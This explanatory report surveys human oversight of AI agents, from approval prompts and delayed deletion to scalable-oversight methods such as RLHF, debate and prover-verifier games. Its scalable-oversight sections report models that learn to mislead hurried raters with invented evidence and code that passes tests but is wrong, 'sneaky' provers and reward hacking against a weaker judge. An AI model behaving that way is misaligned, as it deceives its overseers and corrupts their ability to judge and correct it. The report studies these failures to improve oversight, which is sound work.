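Preventing bad actions may help more than relying on people to stop them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise browser agents in four ways. The method affected how often people faced problematic actions more than it affected how well they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised them through plans.

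### More answers than yes and no

Some platforms do more than ask people to accept or reject each action. OpenAI designed Operator, its browser agent, to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, to require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and to decline some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details before it runs. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers offer "approve", "edit" and "reject" for each kind of action.

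Devin, a coding agent, has separate checkpoints for its plan and its finished code. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), users can attach comments or changes when they review the plan. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as writing a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin.

These options give people more control, but they don't supply missing information. The shop's engineer could edit the deletion command and still not know that 60 customers are on the list.

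### Five ways to clean up the database

The table shows how the shop could set up the task under five designs.

| Design | Who decides, and how long they have | Possible answers | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | The engineer, with no deadline | Yes, yes to similar commands, or no | The agent waits |
| Plan approval | The engineer, before work starts, with no deadline | Approve, edit, comment or reject | Work doesn't start |
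| Prompt showing effects | The engineer, just before the deletion, with no deadline | Delete all, leave out accounts with orders, or refuse | The accounts stay |
| Advance limits | An administrator, before the task; software then decides at once | Allow, ask or never | An "allow" or "never" rule still applies; "ask" waits |
| Delayed deletion | The engineer and support staff, for 30 days | Restore all, restore some, or delete now | The database erases the accounts |

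Prompting for each action has the weakest support. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people shown only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe actions. Many agents also run read-only steps without asking, so the engineer might never see the search that caused the mistake. If every step did produce a prompt, the engineer might be less careful by the time the deletion came up, as Turan's model of a tiring reviewer assumes.

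A plan would show the engineer the search term before the agent did anything. "Delete accounts whose email address contains 'test'" is short enough to think about, and someone who knows the customers might spot the problem. Chen and colleagues' findings support this design, and the higher rejection rate for plans in Claude Code supports it weakly.

But in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), involving users in planning lowered the quality of plans overall, especially those that were already perfect, although it improved a plan that contained an error. The shop's plan would also be incomplete, because nobody knows how many accounts match until the agent has searched. A second checkpoint after the search would help. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming only at the end. Their preference doesn't establish that they would perform better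 that way, since people in the food experiment did better with designs they liked less.

A prompt that shows a command's effects could supply information missing from the plan. The database can run the deletion provisionally, count the records it would remove, and then cancel it. The prompt could then show that the command would delete 4,060 accounts and 212 orders, and that 60 of the accounts had placed those orders. An engineer expecting about 4,000 accounts might think 4,060 looks fine. The orders are a better clue, because the engineer knows that test accounts don't buy anything.

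The prompt could also say that restoring last night's backup would recover the accounts but lose today's orders. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether people can undo an action, but they didn't test this. People might reasonably approve an action more readily if a label says it can be undone, but that would be harmful if the label was wrong.

The approval prompt should probably describe the effects of the agent's action without recommending whether to approve it. This is an inference from aviation, where displays that gave wrong commands did more harm than displays that gave wrong descriptions. None of these agent studies compared the two kinds of display.

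Limits set in advance could protect the customers even if the engineer approved the command without reading it. For example, the administrator could block the deletion of any account that has an order. A general rule against deletions would stop the whole task, and an "ask" rule would return the decision to the engineer's screen, as it usually did in Yan's experiment. A limit of 5,000 deletions would let the mistake through. The administrator therefore has to foresee fairly precisely what could go wrong.

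The rule should apply to the database's contents, not the wording of the command. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports of software that checked the text of commands and missed their effects. Hossain and colleagues tested checks on the combined effects of an agent's actions. For one agent, these checks cut the number of test runs in which it did something unauthorised from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100.

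Engineers may sometimes need to bypass such a limit to make an urgent deletion, as doctors did with the drug alert that delayed treatment. However, none of the agent studies measured how often strict limits delay urgent work.

### Time to notice a mistake

With delayed deletion, the database hides the accounts at once but erases them only after 30 days. The engineer no longer has to catch the mistake by reading the command, because a customer who can't log in may report it. Delayed deletion makes use of Dissanayake and colleagues' finding that people notice visible failures much more readily than silent ones.

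The length of the delay matters a great deal. Suppose each of the 60 customers has a 10% chance of trying to log in and complaining during any 30 days, and that they do so independently. The chance that the shop hears from at least one of them before the deletion becomes permanent is

1 − 0.9^(60 × days ÷ 30)

| Delay | Chance of at least one complaint |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.1% |
| 1 day | 19% |
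| 7 days | 77% |
| 30 days | 99.8% |

Somebody also has to connect the complaint with the clean-up and restore the other 59 accounts.

Yan suggests a short veto window for reversible actions, with the option to undo them afterwards. The undo option is probably more useful, because a ten-second window gives the engineer the same information as a prompt but less time to use it. The drone operators also did better with consent than with a veto, which is another reason for caution, but applying that result to agents is an inference from aviation that none of these studies tested.

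Zhong and colleagues built an undo system that holds an agent's file changes separately until the user accepts them, and shows the agent what each command changed. They gave Claude Code 11 small tasks with hidden side effects, such as a code-checking tool that also deleted files. With the system, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3 it accepted the changes, but the original files were intact, so a user could still have rejected the new versions. No people took part, so the tests don't show whether users would have caught what the agent missed.

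The system also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user with the system and 0.9 without it, and it completed almost the same share of tasks. The system still asks before an agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can make the agent forget a password it has read. If the user doesn't answer in time, the system refuses access. Changes to files wait for review, so they don't become permanent if the user doesn't respond. The shop could copy this default by keeping the hidden accounts until someone confirms the deletion, though it would then have to store data it wanted to remove.

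The shop could also combine several designs. A database rule could protect accounts with orders, the engineer could review the effects once, and a 30-day delay could leave time to restore the accounts of real customers who had never bought anything. None of these studies tested that combination, but each part would still offer some protection if another failed. If the agent also emails customers to say that their accounts are closed, restoring the accounts won't unsend those emails, so the shop would need to block them or have someone approve them before they go out.

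## Human judges with limited time in scalable oversight

An engineer who wrongly approves a deletion damages one database, but a wrong approval can do wider harm when a developer uses it to train an AI model, as Mitchell and colleagues warned. The risk grows as models take on work that people find hard to check. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided.

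### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate new answers. They then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Training a model to win raters' approval can raise approval without improving the answers. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for 60 approvals in all. If training makes the wrong answers more plausible, so that raters approve 60% of them, the total rises to 70, even though the model still gets only 50 questions right.

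Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judge a model's work from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the correct answer, out of two, about a long passage. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

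The table gives results before and after training. The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, with different reward models.

| Task | Wrong answers that people approved | All judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

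Training the model barely increased the number of right answers. People tried as hard as before, with readers using their full three minutes and students spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model's wrong answers to reading questions came with more convincing invented evidence, and its wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote.

None of the rewards came from the hurried raters, so they did not teach the model to fool them. One reading reward model imitated people who had worked without a time limit, and the other used preferences from a public website where visitors compare chatbots. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The experiment shows that training on an imperfect substitute for correctness can produce work that fools people who have a few minutes to check it, but it doesn't show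 that a longer limit would have protected them.

Wen and colleagues used small models that are now several generations old. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar problem in a much stronger Google model judged by a weaker AI model instead of people. As training on maths problems continued, the judge approved more solutions while the share of correct ones fell.

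### Training answers that hurried people can check

Developers can also try to make answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that when they rewarded a model only for correct answers to school maths problems, it became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. People with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

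Their alternative, checkability training, trains a small "verifier" model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger model then learns a helpful role, which rewards correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, which rewards wrong solutions that convince it. The researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes these solutions, then repeat the process. The verifier should become harder to fool, which pushes the helpful solutions towards a form that a weak checker can follow.

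In the main test with people, 75 raters made nearly 16,000 judgements. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions from later rounds. By the end, those solutions were about as easy to judge as the ones the model produced before training, and more of them were correct. The model was still less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

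A clear style is a safeguard only if people can also spot wrong solutions written in that style, and the evidence from people on this is much weaker. Raters' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but this was a pilot in which ten raters saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

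Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose splitting the work between two models to avoid the legibility tax. One model solves the problem as accurately as it can, and the other, a "translator", rewrites the solution so that a weaker system can check it, keeping the same answer. The reviewer would then depend on a faithful translation, since a tidy argument for a wrong answer could be more dangerous than a messy one.

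### Debate with human judges

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Supporters of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. An opponent that points out the flaw could save a judge with little time from having to search the whole answer.

The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about a passage they had not read in full, but the arguments did not make them more accurate. The same team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and accuracy still did not improve.

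Debate did help human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which also used reading questions. Kirchner and colleagues describe the judges in Parrish's work as time-limited, while Wen and colleagues report that evaluators in the 2024 study were told to do their best without time constraints. That contrast fits the idea that judges need time to benefit from a debate. But people wrote the arguments in Parrish's work and language models wrote them in the 2024 study, so time is only one possible explanation.

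Having plenty of time doesn't guarantee that human judges benefit from AI assistance. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave one group of raters two opposing AI cases about whether a sentence was accurate. Raters in the study averaged about four minutes per sentence and could answer "can't confidently assess". The opposing cases did not significantly improve the group's accuracy, and the researchers suspect that raters may have ignored them.

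In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges were more accurate with debate than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is right half the time. Consultancy resembles an ordinary approval prompt, which also presents one proposal and one set of reasons for it. More skilled advocates improved the results of debate but worsened those of consultancy. *Confirmation bias* describes another study, in which stronger AI consultants got judges to agree more often and made them less accurate.

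Later studies recorded how sure judges were as well as which side they chose. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Judges chose between two statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate of up to about 600 words and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

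The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but random guessing would have scored 50%. The reported percentages suggest that about 90 people judged these debates, too few to be sure that their final accuracy was better than chance. The researchers had also recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs about each topic. Debate may therefore be better at correcting mistaken beliefs than at reliably leading people to the truth.

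True claims may also have little advantage over false ones when the judge knows little. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims to people with low confidence, but false claims were less persuasive to people already confident in the truth. Scalable oversight is meant for questions on which judges have little basis for confidence. But a debate adds an opponent who can attack the false claim, which may restore some of the advantage.

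### Debate as a way to train models

Kenton and colleagues used debate during training. One copy of a model solved a maths problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic than without one. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

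This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also prevented the critic from fully explaining some flaws. A human judge with a deadline might need such limits even more, but the experiment had no human judges.

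*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise studies debate mainly as a way to label answers for training. It cites research in which every oversight method tested became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate also doesn't always help AI judges. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has documented a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

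### Dividing the rating work

Another way to save raters' time is to give them only the cases on which an AI rater has low confidence. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, which careful human raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. Their AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed.

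The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority verdict of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller.

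Different groups then saw different parts of the AI's work on the doubtful sentences. People over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with either its confidence or its reasoning and evidence. On sentences where the AI was wrong, these groups did significantly worse than people working alone. Seeing only the verdict did not cause a significant drop.

The only version that significantly improved overall accuracy showed search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

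| Sentences | No help | Search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| AI's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| AI's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| All doubtful sentences | 69.3% | 73.3% |

The AI's quotations could still be useful when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. This partly supports Tim Miller's proposal to show people the evidence and leave the verdict to them.

With these quotations and more ratings for each sentence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some raters had taken part before, so practice may explain part of the improvement over 89.3%. In a later round, individual raters working alone averaged 82.7% across all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. The quotations no longer helped significantly, and the AI's full output made raters less accurate. A company that chose its rating screen after one trial could therefore be using the wrong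 one a few months later.

### Harder tasks in 2026

Two studies in 2026 found much less benefit on other kinds of work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined human ratings with those of GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents and deception. Routing questions by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the deception tests, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

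Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for tasks where people had more to contribute. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on problems such as recognising unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they often made mistakes on different items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

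No routing method consistently came close to that. Across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and raters, even the best routing rule for each combination, picked afterwards, scored an average of 0.3 points below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

Help from an AI also seemed to make people repeat its mistakes. In one version, Google's Gemini split each task into parts and filled in its high-confidence answers. People were 64.5% accurate overall with this help and 62.5% accurate without it. But on items that Gemini alone got wrong, their accuracy was 21.8% with the help and 36.2% without it. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the gap.

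The second pair of figures may matter more than the first for training. Labels from the assisted raters would be slightly more accurate on average, but they would more often reward the model for its own mistakes. When the AI is already the better rater, the main reason to pay for human ratings is to correct those mistakes.

### What a yes or no leaves out

When a rater picks the better of two answers, the choice doesn't show how sure they are. Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B, and each thinks there is a 55% chance that A is better. If they can only pick a winner, all ten pick A, just as they would if each were 95% sure.

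Reward models commonly turn such choices into scores with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

P(people prefer A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A stated probability p therefore corresponds to a gap of log[p ÷ (1 − p)] between the two scores. The table assumes that raters who have an "unsure" option use it whenever they are less than 75% sure.

| | Each rater 55% sure | Each rater 95% sure |
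|---|---|---|
| Must pick a winner | 10 votes for A | 10 votes for A |
| May answer "unsure" | 10 unsure | 10 votes for A |
| States a probability | 55% | 95% |
| Score gap that fits the probability | 0.20 | 2.94 |

When all ten votes go to one answer, no finite gap between the two scores fits best, so training keeps widening the gap until some other limit stops it. A slight preference for the more fluent answer could then lead to as large a reward as near certainty. The "unsure" option prevents this for close calls, but raters who are 80% sure and 99% sure still cast the same vote. The film-question experiments suggest that raters may also rarely choose "unsure" once they have seen an AI's answer.

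Human raters differ, so they will often split their votes on a close pair, and the split shows that the pair was close. Kenton and colleagues made use of such splits by asking their AI judge eight times and averaging the votes, so a solution with six of the eight votes scored 0.75. A developer who pays one person to judge each pair gets only one vote, which can't show a split.

Stated probabilities are useful only if raters have a reason to report them honestly. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a right judgement made with 100% confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" always paid $2. A student who was 55% sure would expect to earn

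0.55 × $9 + 0.45 × $1 = $5.40

by claiming certainty, compared with $3.10 at 75% confidence. The researchers wanted to discourage fence-sitting, and they warn against treating these answers as true probabilities. For their main results, they counted anything above 50% as approval.

Judges can report their confidence honestly and still be wrong. After training, the readers in that study marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. A reward based on their confidence would have favoured some of those answers more strongly than a reward based on a simple yes or no.

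Confidence ratings were more informative in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Judges who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85. Keeping only those high-confidence verdicts would leave 276 of every 1,000 labels and reduce the number of errors from 387 to about 69. But the labels kept would probably cover easier questions, so a model trained on them might learn less about the hard ones.

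The researchers also combined judges' answers into group verdicts, which were 62.5% accurate when every vote counted equally and 65.3% accurate when confident judges got more weight. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, in which case the difference is only two groups. None of these studies trained one model on yes-or-no verdicts and another on graded verdicts from the same people, so the advantage of graded labels for training human-rated models is still an inference.

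### How much time raters need

The effect of the deadline is also an inference. Wen and colleagues gave every reader three minutes, and Kirchner and colleagues gave every rater in their main test 45 seconds. Both studies varied the AI's training, not the time limit. Laboratory experiments with timers make it plausible that longer limits would improve raters' verdicts, but they used simpler tasks and did not train a model on the results. Shi and colleagues recorded how long raters took and found that substantially longer times were not consistently associated with higher accuracy.

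Extra time also means fewer labels for the same money. In 150 hours, raters could make 3,000 three-minute judgements or 900 ten-minute ones. If their errors are random, the larger set may be better, because opposite errors tend to cancel out. If most raters accept the same plausible mistake in the AI's output, more labels only train the reward model more strongly to accept it. The smaller set would then be better if the extra seven minutes let raters find the mistake.

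A direct test would randomly assign the same answers to raters with either three or ten minutes and pay for the same total hours in each group. Researchers would train one model on each group's verdicts, then have experts without a time limit check how often each model was right and how often its wrong answers fooled new raters. Asking half of each group for a probability would also test the answer format.
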